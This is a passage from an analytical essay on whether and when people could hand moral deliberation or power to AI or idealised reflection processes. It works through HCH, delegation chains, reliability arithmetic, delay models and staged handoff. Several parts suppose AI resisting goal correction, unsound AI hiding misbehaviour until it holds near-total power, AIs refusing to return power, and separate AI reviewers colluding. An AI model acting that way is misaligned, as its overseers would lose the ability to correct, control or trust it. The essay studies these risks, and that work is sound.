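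Another critic pointed out that copies of Hugh share all their unselfish values, so they have less reason to fight each other or hide bad news. Wentworth thinks this wouldn't fix the main problem, since most people in bureaucracies already mean well, and a copy who wants to help can still misunderstand the question.

This critic then suggested that the objection shows only that HCH is inefficient. HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other, much as scientists do. The person at the top could pass the question unchanged to every team, so that one bad way of splitting it wouldn't ruin the final answer.

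Wentworth thinks capability is the limit. If Hugh can't distinguish real experts from prestigious frauds, he probably can't identify the people who can, and adding another layer of copies doesn't help. Passing the question on unchanged doesn't remove the problem, because its wording may already differ from what Hugh wanted to know.

In the end, they disagreed about whether anyone would notice the missing questions. The critic was fairly confident that a hand-picked team with access to HCH would solve each new problem within a couple of weeks. Wentworth replied that if the team can't list the important questions beforehand, watching HCH work won't reveal which ones it has missed. He granted that the same argument applies to everyone's own reasoning. But people have no alternative to their own reasoning, so a faithful simulation of a Long Reflection would do at least as well as they would have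 done anyway. HCH doesn't offer that assurance because it is a different way of thinking.

A perfect simulation does as well as the deliberation it copies, though both may fall far below an absolute threshold. The claims that HCH would match that deliberation and that it would reach the threshold each need a separate argument.

Some of HCH's supporters rely on a much weaker claim than equivalence to a long-lived thinker. One of them says the safety argument requires only that a large team of non-expert copies could be as capable as an expert. For example, an enormous number of copies of an ordinary business owner might draft a contract at least as well as an expert business owner. This is more plausible than equivalence because people know how to check parts of a contract. It is less reassuring for population ethics, where people don't agree on what a correct answer would look like. Wentworth's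 critic conceded that a Long Reflection might be one of the tasks least suited to HCH, because the people in it would probably have to change a great deal, and a copy who thinks for only one day can't change much. A system that people could afford to train would also have far fewer copies than HCH, so it could do far less checking.

### Only having to choose a better successor

If no process available today is capable enough, today's process may only need to pick a better successor, which then picks a better one in turn. *Humans Reflecting on HRH* turns this idea into a definition. In each round, a person receives information about the world and the best statement of human values so far. After deliberating, they produce an improved statement and an improved reflection process, which runs the next round. They could replace themselves with someone wiser, run experiments or build better AI tools.

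The post claims that HRH is the best reflection process people could achieve "up to constant factors", meaning a rival design could gain only a limited head start. If you could think of a better process, the version of you inside HRH could also think of it and use it in the next round. The same goes for better people to put in the process and better ways to protect it from errors. People have to use their current process to find whatever process they end up with.

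This argument is about the comparator. If it works, no reflection process that people could reach beats HRH, which is the most a comparative standard could require. It doesn't show that HRH would reach an acceptable outcome, and according to the post, HRH might not converge on human values. There might be a better account of those values that people could never think of, however many rounds they had. HRH also isn't an available option, because nobody can run it.

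The argument also infers too quickly that idealised people would do what they could do. In a separate discussion of indirect normativity, someone suggested that idealised people could isolate parts of the process and study them from outside, which would catch any bug that people can anticipate now. A sceptic replied that they might notice a flaw only after they had altered themselves, when it was too late. To avoid that, the people at the start need to think of this precaution and carry it out properly. If the first round made everyone slightly too confident in their own conclusions, the people in the second round might see no need for precautions.

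The appendix on indirect normativity in *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses a chain of this kind to define an AI's goal. It works like this:

1. The AI considers many possible futures, and you compare the people in them to whom you could delegate. Usually these are versions of yourself from tomorrow.
2. You judge only what happened to them. If one of them missed a meal and another got fed, you would probably prefer the one who ate.
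3. The AI predicts whom your favourite would choose next, then whom that person would choose, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI picks an action according to how much the last delegate would like it.

You only have to recognise a slightly better judge than yourself. That delegate can also choose another person, or a machine, if they expect it to decide more wisely. You therefore never have to judge the far future, which might contain alien forms of life whose moral importance you don't yet have the concepts to assess.

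ARC thinks this doesn't require an AI that can predict the opinions of a person many thousands of steps away, though it seems to. The AI could keep people safe, acquire resources and influence for them, and wait for them to work out what they want. An unaligned AI planning to seize power would have to reason about a similar chain, in which it gathers resources for future copies of itself. Beyond that, an aligned AI would only need to understand what people mean by being safe and how they would like to develop.

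ARC admits that small errors at each step could send the chain "off the rails". It considers this risk essentially inevitable because people already live with it. What you do today affects what kind of person you will be tomorrow, and that person's choices affect who you will be the day after. ARC doesn't know whether the chain leads somewhere good, but says the question is basically the same without AI. This reply is comparative. It gives people who would otherwise rely on their future selves no reason to reject the chain, but it doesn't show that the chain meets an absolute standard, such as a 95% chance of success.

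A later answer on behalf of ARC, in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, is more cautious about the scheme's purpose. It says AI should give people the time and safety to decide how they want to reflect, and that people should choose when to involve AI in moral deliberation. Every proposal its author had seen for replacing the normal process seemed "really bad".

### How reliable each step has to be

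Long chains demand high reliability at each step because small chances of error compound. If each step goes right with probability *q*, and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step chain has only a 37% chance of success. For a 95% chance, each step needs to be 99.95% reliable. To beat a weak alternative that succeeds 30% of the time, each step needs to be only about 98.8% reliable.

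| Steps | Reliability per step to end at 95% | Reliability per step to end above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.49% | 88.7% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 99.88% |

At 100 steps, the comparative standard allows about 23 times as many errors as the absolute one. But both standards become much stricter as the number of steps grows. If people delegated to their next-day selves for a century, they would take about 36,500 steps. A 95% chance of success would then require a ruinous error rate of no more than about one in 700,000 steps, and even a 30% chance would require no more than about one in 30,000.

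These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody ever fixes one. Real errors may come in clusters, since a delegate who has joined a cult will probably choose another member as the next delegate. Clustering can make the whole chain safer than the table suggests, because the errors fall in the same few possible histories, but it also makes those histories very hard to rescue.

Fixing errors changes the arithmetic much more. Suppose a process that is in a good state has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, and a broken one has a 9% chance of repair. In the long run, the share of time it spends in a good state is

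0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90%.

This holds for any number of steps and doesn't depend on where the process starts. Even a process that begins broken has about a 79% chance of being in a good state after 20 steps. Without repair, a process with the same 1% chance of breaking would almost certainly fail within 1,000 steps.

Each standard now requires a minimum repair rate. If a process has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, it needs a 19% chance of repair at each step to be working 95% of the time in the long run, but only about a 0.43% chance to stay above 30%. People who want a reliable process may therefore get further by making it better at noticing mistakes than by trying to prevent every one. But even a process that works 90% of the time has a 10% chance of being broken when it takes an irreversible action at a random moment.

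Some breakages may also be permanent. If one in ten is, and a good process has a 0.9% chance of a repairable failure and a 0.1% chance of a permanent one at each step, the chance of being in a good state falls to about 83% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000, and eventually approaches zero. Even if a process is excellent at repairing ordinary mistakes, its long-run success can depend almost entirely on avoiding the rare ones it can't repair.

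### Whether errors would repair themselves

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's argument for expecting corrigible agents, which help their overseers correct them, to repair errors in their values. An agent usually prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it starts with a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion will probably persist or drift further with each generation. But a corrigible agent would rather build successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if its own aren't quite right yet. Christiano compares chains of ordinary agents to walking along a balance beam, and chains of corrigible ones to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the middle.

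A critic of this idea compares a corrigible agent to a space probe that people can reprogram only by radio. People on Earth could switch the probe between many programming languages, but if they accidentally uploaded instructions that didn't work, it could never be reprogrammed again. This corresponds to the permanent breakage in the model. Another critic notes that the agent must keep monitoring its own corrigibility while its way of thinking changes, and considers that fragile.

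More recent work also suggests that repair won't happen by itself. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals. An AI that has learned 90% of what people want might resist the correction that would teach it the rest. The paper proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels, without making the AI perform worse. If this works for powerful systems, it would make repair more likely with little loss of capability. But somebody would still have to notice the error and request the change, which may be the hardest part when the error is moral.

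Improvements can also make later repair less likely. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, 2025) finds that changes which raise an agent's expected performance can undermine the conditions it needs to keep learning reliably. The paper compares policies that pursue performance alone with one that requires changes to pass two checks that preserve the ability to learn. Similarly, a reflection process that judged successors only by their answers to today's moral questions could choose one that gives better answers but is worse at discovering its own mistakes.

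### Trusting a successor one can't predict

Choosing a more capable successor means trusting it to make decisions that nobody can work out in advance. Similarly, someone driving to a new city plans the route but not every step after arriving, because they trust their future self to manage. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, have tried to prove when such trust is justified. Demski and Garrabrant describe two problems that any solution has to avoid.

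The Löbian obstacle affects agents that reason by formal proof. Such an agent might want to trust its successor on the grounds that anything either of them can prove is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that everything it proves is true can prove any statement, including false ones. The procrastination paradox affects agents that trust their future selves for no reason. They can put off a task forever, always confident that they will do it later.

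As of 2019, the results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which look for an option that meets a threshold rather than the best one. A satisficer resembles someone who holds the absolute standard, because it checks whether a successor can be shown to be good enough, while an expected-value maximiser checks whether changing the successor would make things better.

There are now preliminary results for maximisers too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust this way: one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they take whatever action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. It avoids the Löbian obstacle because its agents use probabilities instead of proofs.

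Demski and colleagues can easily show that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its entire policy at once. This result is of little use, because the agent then has no later decisions to trust. Their most interesting theorem concerns an agent that makes each decision separately and knows only what rule its later decisions will follow. Such an agent has no reason to modify itself if several strong assumptions hold. One is that a self-modification can change only a single response and can't trigger another modification. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

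They expect more realistic theorems to still include some limit on self-modification, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good when it will never have seen all the consequences. The same is true of a civilisation choosing a permanent successor.

Proofs of this kind also concern only whether an agent would want to change its successor. If the first agent has the wrong population ethics, a perfect theorem about trust shows that it will be content with successors that keep the mistake. In the model with *a* and *c*, such theorems could help keep *a* from falling along the chain but couldn't raise its starting value. Human beings also aren't agents of the kind these theorems describe. Demski is now working on a case closer to the human one, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile published by MATS, the research training programme where he is a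 mentor. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one reasoner with limited computing power and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

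## Delay, irreversibility and partial delegation

People who don't yet trust any process with permanent power can put off the choice. Under the comparative standard, waiting is one more alternative to compare. Its value depends on how much the process would improve and what could go wrong in the meantime.

Suppose delegating today gives *g* = 0.60, and 20 more years of work would raise this to 0.90. Let *h* now stand for the risk, in each year of waiting, of losing the chance. A war might destroy civilisation, for example, or a rival might hand power to a worse process. If losing the chance always means failure, waiting succeeds with probability

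0.90 × (1 − *h*)²⁰.

| Yearly risk *h* | Chance of success if people wait | Comparative standard | Absolute standard, *t* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 | Wait | Wait |
| 2% | 0.60 | About equal | Wait |
| 3% | 0.49 | Delegate now | Wait |
| 10% | 0.11 | Delegate now | Wait |

The break-even risk is about 2% a year. Someone with a threshold of 0.85 has to wait in every row, because a 0.60 chance of success is too low today and 0.90 will be high enough later. At a yearly risk of 10%, waiting cuts the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.11. Someone with a threshold of 0.95 can never delegate if the chance of success never rises above 0.90.

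A defender of the absolute standard could apply the threshold to the whole plan, including the wait. The 20-year plan then meets the 0.85 threshold only if the yearly risk is below about 0.3%. At any higher risk, neither waiting nor delegating today passes, and the standard gives no way to choose between them.

The example may also understate the case for waiting, since losing the chance to delegate need not end in disaster. If people would still have a 30% chance of an acceptable outcome without delegating, the break-even risk rises to about 3.4%.

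Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, argues that people should keep delaying the deployment of a superintelligent system as long as the yearly percentage growth in its chance of success is greater than the yearly background risk, *h*. If the chance rises from 0.60 to 0.61 in a year, it has grown by 1.7%, so the wait is justified if *h* is below 1.7%. A rise from 0.90 to 0.91 is growth of only 1.1%, so *h* would have to be below 1.1%.

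Binder concludes that if the background risk never falls below some positive level, people should eventually deploy the system however dangerous it is, because otherwise extinction is certain. Someone with an unreachable threshold would instead never deploy it. But Binder's conclusion doesn't follow if people can bring the background risk close to zero, and the model ignores outcomes worse than extinction.

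The right time to deploy also depends on whose survival counts. If the danger of deployment falls by 10% a year and humanity's background risk is 0.1% a year, then under Binder's rule, humanity should deploy once the danger is down to about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly risk to itself would accept a danger of about 9%. Publishing a safety technique that cut the danger from 12% to 6% could therefore backfire, because the government would deploy when humanity would do better to wait.

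### The value of keeping the choice open

Waiting to entrust the future to a reflection process can be worthwhile even if the process never improves, because people may find out whether it is any good. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the concept of quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and people can learn more.

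*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) explains the idea with a two-period model of land development. In this version with invented numbers, building on a wild valley now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, the development has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100.

- Building now has an expected value of 10 + 60 − 40 = 30.
- Waiting, and then deciding without any new information, has an expected value of 20.
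- Waiting, and then building only if the news is good, has an expected value of 0.60 × 100 = 60.

Someone who overlooks the chance to learn more will build now, because they value building at 30 and waiting at only 20. The quasi-option value is the 40 they left out, and including it raises the value of waiting to 60, which makes waiting the better choice. If building now earned 50 in the first period instead of 10, it would be worth 70 in total, and building now would be better. Arrow and Fisher were explicit that irreversibility counts against an action but doesn't rule it out.

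The same reasoning applies to a reflection process. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a process is sound and would certainly succeed, and a 40% chance that it would certainly fail. The human alternative succeeds 30% of the time. If people can find out which kind of process they have before delegating, their chance of success is

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72,

compared with 0.60 if they delegate immediately. The wait is worthwhile as long as the total risk of losing the chance is below about 17%. But if people can't tell a sound process from an unsound one, as Dai's list of human flaws suggests, they gain nothing by looking for longer.

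Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish learning that requires development from learning that doesn't. Biologists can study a valley's medicinal plants without building on it, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. The case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing. Both kinds of learning matter for handoff. Researchers can study an AI's motives without giving it any power, but they may have to give it power they can't take back to see how it behaves when nobody can stop it.

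### How long people could wait

Ord thinks the Long Reflection should ideally last thousands of years. In his reply to Dai, he says he has calculated an upper bound of millions of years before humanity starts to lose appreciable fractions of its future. Waiting therefore loses few resources for a long time, and the yearly risk limits the wait much sooner. If 1,000 years of reflection would raise *g* from 0.60 to 0.99, waiting beats delegating now only if the average risk is below about 0.05% a year. If the same gain took 10,000 years, the risk would have to be below about 0.005% a year.

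This is a strong reason for Ord's order of events, in which humanity puts out "the current fires" and builds good defences before it settles down to think. He also places the Long Reflection before superintelligence and believes MacAskill did too. In his view, people can reflect without running the risk of building superintelligence.

Dai agrees that the long process should come before superintelligence, but doubts that humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected itself. People might get permanently stuck in a set of values, or become overconfident and stop reflecting too soon. Dai counts both as possible existential catastrophes. Ord grants that "first eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification, but still thinks the order is roughly right.

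In the waiting model, they disagree about whether *h* can fall before *g* rises, though neither has to come first. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century as people correct themselves, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving, however long the process takes. If the risk stays at 0.1%, the chance is about 37% over 1,000 years and practically zero over 10,000. Dai's proposal therefore also needs early progress on security, so that people survive long enough to correct their flaws.

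Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that reducing the risk might itself require permanent choices. One example would be creating a world body with lasting power to police dangerous technology. People would then have to make a large irreversible decision before the period meant to prepare them for such decisions.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021) argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that the waiting itself could be a disaster. He argues that small local changes are correlated and, within a few decades, add up to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world of discussion and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could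 block every attempt, and the regime might last forever.

Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill proposed stopping ordinary change, which answers much of the objection. A ban on superintelligence and interstellar settlement would leave people free to change their laws, families and most of their technology. But after a thousand years of ordinary politics, their values could still drift into ones that nobody today would endorse, without anyone having taken a radical step.

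Hanson's worry about how the period ends also applies to Ord's narrower version. Someone has to enforce the ban throughout, and someone has to decide when to lift it. Without the formal structure that Ord wants to avoid, it is unclear who could declare the reflection finished.

Waiting might not improve people's judgement. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. A comment under *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that deliberation may have worked as well as it has only because of competition. The commenter notes that the norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because people adopted them to avoid being conquered. If nobody learns anything in a thousand peaceful years and *g* is still 0.60, any yearly risk makes the wait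 a mistake.

### Bostrom's case for short delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for much shorter waits. He considers only the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy unless the risk that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

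When safety improves over time in Bostrom's model, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. The delays are longest at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. The exception is that people should never launch if the danger is extreme and barely falls.

Bostrom's short delays depend heavily on whose future counts. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is above the 2% break-even risk in the waiting example. At that rate, waiting 20 years gives a living person a 0.54 chance of seeing an acceptable outcome, compared with 0.60 if people delegate now. For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, *h* is only the risk that humanity loses its chance, which might be far lower. Bostrom cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can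 in theory be best from an impersonal perspective, which also counts future generations.

Replying to criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the paper's stance all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view. A critic there expects people to cite the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström already reads it as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent.

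Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once people have the finished system to study, with the fastest gains in the first weeks or months. He therefore often favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before deployment. This result matters even to people who reject his stance, because the best length of wait depends on when progress comes. Suppose *g* rises from 0.60 to 0.85 in the first five years and reaches 0.90 only after 20. At a yearly risk of 3%, a five-year wait gives a 0.73 chance of success, compared with 0.60 for delegating now and 0.49 for waiting the full 20 years. Immediate delegation was the best option at 3% in the table only because the table included no shorter wait.

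If a delay is fixed in advance, people can't adjust it as they learn more. Bostrom also models a policy in which the launch date depends on safety tests. At first, people don't know which of seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, a new system has, and they run another test each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are good at exposing very risky systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so passing them wouldn't establish that a system met a threshold of 0.95. The policy also helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on a bad result.

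Bostrom doesn't treat his models as policy advice, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. Enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, or a short moratorium could become permanent. An estimate of *h* has to include both the dangers the pause creates and those that exist anyway.

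### Is human control just as irreversible?

The case for waiting assumes that humans can hand over power later but can't get it back once they do. Bentham's Bulldog disputes this, arguing that if irreversibility means we shouldn't hand off power until we are sure we should, it also means we shouldn't leave power with humans until we are sure of that choice. AIs could hold power for a while and then pass it back, just as humans could hold it for a while and then pass it to AIs. Humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

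He is right that neither option is automatically reversible, but that doesn't make them equally hard to reverse. Suppose AIs would govern acceptably with probability 0.60 and humans with probability 0.50. If the AIs turn out badly, people recover power 10% of the time. If humans turn out badly, they pass power to the AIs 40% of the time. Allowing for one switch, the chances of success are

- AIs first: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.62;
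- humans first: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.62.

Humans are the worse rulers in this example, but starting with them is just as good because it is then easier to change course. If failing humans gave up power only 10% of the time, starting with them would give 0.53, and handing off first would be clearly better.

Bentham's Bulldog expects selection pressures to favour turning critical decisions over to AIs, which suggests that the two switches aren't equally likely. If he is right, power tends to move from humans to AIs, and getting it back means working against the same pressures. People would most want it back from AIs with bad aims, which would also be the least willing to return it. An AI might also never die, whereas human tyrants who cling to power eventually do.

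The best argument against delay is that humans could lose the option of handing off to reflective AIs later. While they wait, AIs that pursue profit without regard for ethics might take over the economy, which might make that handoff impossible. This risk is a good reason to prevent the takeover, but it is a reason to hand off early only if people can't prevent it.

### Handing over part of the power

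People can hand over control provisionally, rather than permanently or not at all. If they can correct a failure, they need less confidence before they start. Suppose someone requires a 95% chance of avoiding *irreversible* failure. A process with *g* = 0.60 can meet this requirement if people catch and undo seven out of every eight failures, which leaves a 5% chance of a permanent one. Undoing a failure gives people another try but doesn't by itself produce an acceptable future.

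Because partial handoff is also an option, permanent handoff has to be better than the best partial arrangement as well as human rule. The comparative standard can therefore justify a limited handoff today without justifying an unlimited one.

**Authority that people can withdraw.** Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handoff should come with a legal process, like a constitutional convention, that would let humans retake control. In the example with one switch, increasing the chance of recovering power from failing AIs from 10% to 60% would raise the value of starting with AIs from 0.62 to 0.72.

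A law that lets people recall the AIs would achieve nothing if the AIs could ignore it, so people would need to keep control of something the AIs depend on, such as their hardware. People would also need to remember how to govern. After 50 years of AI administration, a country might have the right to dismiss its AIs but have nobody else who could run its power grid. A recall also couldn't undo some decisions, such as sending out probes that have already left the galaxy. And if a recall is easy to trigger, a faction that wants power for itself might use it to remove good AIs.

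**Handoff by stages.** Bentham's Bulldog wants people to give AIs more power as the evidence of alignment grows. Each stage works like an exploratory well. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a process is sound, and an unsound one gives itself away half the time at each stage. After four stages without trouble, the chance that it is sound is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5⁴) = 0.96,

so a process that began far below a threshold of 0.95 now passes.

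This fails completely if an unsound process waits until the last stage to misbehave. People then learn nothing from the four good stages, and the chance is still 0.60. An honest process could also do well at running a company and badly at population ethics, which a company never has to settle. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the case for a small first step depends on how much it reveals. Stages don't help if the problem appears only when the process has near-total power. The stages can also be hard to stop, because by the third people may rely on the AIs so much that they approve the fourth whatever the evidence shows.

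**Humans nearby, AIs far away.** Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decide how to use the rest. For someone who mainly wants familiar human life to continue, this greatly reduces how much would be lost if the AIs chose badly. A totalist should still want almost as much evidence for this arrangement as for a complete handoff, because nearly all the value at stake is in the resources the AIs would control.

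The arrangement also depends on a border that humans couldn't defend. AIs with most of the universe's resources could take the solar system whenever they wanted, so humans would still be trusting them to keep the agreement. Even well-behaved AIs might not be able to protect the solar system, since Bentham's Bulldog himself expects that small groups could one day threaten civilisations spread across galaxies. Some people would also object to what happened far away even if it never affected them. Bentham's Bulldog admits that most people might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be a vast number of barely happy lives.

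**Agreement among separate AIs.** His proposal that leading models from several companies must agree on a plan works best if their mistakes are independent. In that case, if three models each approve 20% of bad plans, all three approve only 0.8% of them. But if they share a blind spot that covers 10% of bad plans, about 11% get through, and adding more models with the same blind spot can't bring this below 10%. Collusion would have the same effect.

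Requiring agreement also blocks good plans. If each model independently approves 90% of them, three models agree on 73% and five on 59%. Every rejection prolongs the wait, and each year of waiting carries risk. If one model accepts totalism and another a critical-level theory, they might veto each other's ideal worlds and agree only on a cautious plan that both consider mediocre. That could be good enough for someone who only requires avoiding catastrophe, but someone who wants a near-best future might do better with a single model that had the right values, if they could identify it.

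## What evidence could show that a standard is met

The evidence needed to identify a model with the right values depends on the standard. Under the comparative standard, people can give the process and its comparator the same questions and see which does better. Under the absolute standard, they have to show that failures are rare, including in cases unlike any that people have tried.

### How many trials each claim needs

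A process that fails with probability *p* in each independent trial gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, this probability drops below 5% at 59 trials. So after 59 trials without a failure, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

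| Failure rate to rule out | Where it matters | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | A threshold of 0.95 | 60 |
| 1% | A threshold of 0.99 | 300 |
| 0.05% | Each step of a 100-step chain that must succeed 95% of the time | 6,000 |

If the process fails once, people need 93 trials instead of 59 to rule out a 5% failure rate. A process that fails 1% of the time easily meets a threshold of 0.95, but it has only about a 55% chance of completing 60 trials without a failure.

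A comparative claim can need far fewer trials. If a process answers 60% of questions acceptably and the alternative answers 30%, testing each on about 30 questions gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But if the alternative answers 55% acceptably, the figure given earlier for humans advised by AI, the same test needs about 1,200 questions for each. Giving both the same questions can reduce these numbers, because a hard question then lowers both scores.

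All these figures assume that the trials resemble the real decision. Sixty good decisions about hospital budgets say little about whether to fill distant galaxies with digital minds. Suppose a process has a 5% failure rate on familiar kinds of question and a 50% failure rate on unfamiliar ones. If there is a 10% chance that the real decision is unfamiliar, the overall risk of failure is

0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 50% = 9.5%,

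and the process misses the 0.95 threshold despite its good record. More trials on familiar questions wouldn't reveal this.

### Why the comparison is also hard

A comparative test needs someone to mark the answers, but there is no agreed set of correct answers in ethics. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program meant to automate moral expertise. A medical ethicist rated possible responses to cases such as a patient refusing treatment, and the program looked for a rule that explained all her judgements. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks.

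The problem is worse for population ethics, since a totalist and a critical-level theorist might grade the same answer in opposite ways. Whether the process passed would then depend on who graded its answers.

Low-stakes trials can also rank an AI and a human government in the wrong order, even if both answer the same questions, because the temptations of real power may affect them differently. Suppose the AI decides well in 90% of trials and the humans in 70%, but real power would lower the AI's figure to 50% and the humans' to 60%. People can guess how much power corrupts human governments from the many they have seen, but they have no such record for AIs.

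Researchers have therefore measured things that are easier to observe, such as which answers people prefer and how closely a model agrees with experts.

### AI as mediator and representative

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. The study had 5,734 participants, who discussed social and political questions in small groups. Each discussion went like this:

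1. Each member wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and gave the group the leading statements to rank.
4. Members criticised the winner, the system revised it, and they chose between the old and new versions.

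*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and often moved towards a shared view. The findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample.

This result is comparative, but it concerns how well a statement expresses common ground. A mediator that helped a group converge on a mistake would still score well. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it.

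*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, emphasises that the system is fast and fair and could work for very large groups, and doesn't rest its case on superhuman mediation. It also notes that the system gave minority views too much weight after reading members' critiques. This is a fault if the aim is to represent a group accurately, but it could be an advantage in a reflection process, because minority views are sometimes right, as opposition to slavery was when few people held it.

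*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a later study, compared AI and human mediators who prepared people for a negotiation, and its results were less favorable to AI. Participants' own short-term ratings were broadly similar for both, but the AI's messages contained affirming content almost twice as often (36.6% of the time against 18.9%). On average, people who talked to the AI came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. This suggests that the AI was hardening people's positions, an effect that the short-term ratings alone would not have revealed.

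The choice of comparator also matters here. The human mediators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) were other crowd workers, so even a clear win over them wouldn't show that an AI was better than a professional mediator.

An AI could also take part on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for their users, since AI mediators still require people to read and write a lot. Such a representative could be what political theorists call a delegate, which copies its user's views, or a trustee, which uses its own judgement about the user's interests.

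*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as delegates and as trustees for 100 invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how a "yes" or "no" would affect the voter in the short and long term, in some versions over 30 years, and voted for the option with the higher total. The study covered five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination, and fifteen on which they don't.

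When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, their votes moved towards the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested topics, the votes moved towards the model's default answer, the one it gave without a description of a voter. Agreement with that default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

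On the topics with expert agreement, every model's default was already the expert view. So both results could be explained by a trustee voting for what the model already believes. The experiment can't separate good judgement about a voter's interests from the model's own opinions, and nobody checked the 30-year estimates against actual outcomes.

### Comparisons of moral reasoning

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked human assessors to compare pairs of answers to moral dilemmas, without telling them to look for a particular verdict. The assessors judged how well each answer identified what mattered, weighed it, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and noticed missing information.

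In the first experiment, 590 assessors compared six language models with members of the public on 12 published dilemmas. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five measures, and GPT-4o did better on four. The researchers had picked the best human answer to each dilemma, so this was a harder test than a comparison with a random member of the public.

The second experiment used 12 new dilemmas that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score that implies it would win about 41% of comparisons with a human answer. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But someone who had seen only the first experiment would have concluded that AI was at least as good as people, which shows how much a comparative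 verdict can depend on who writes the questions.

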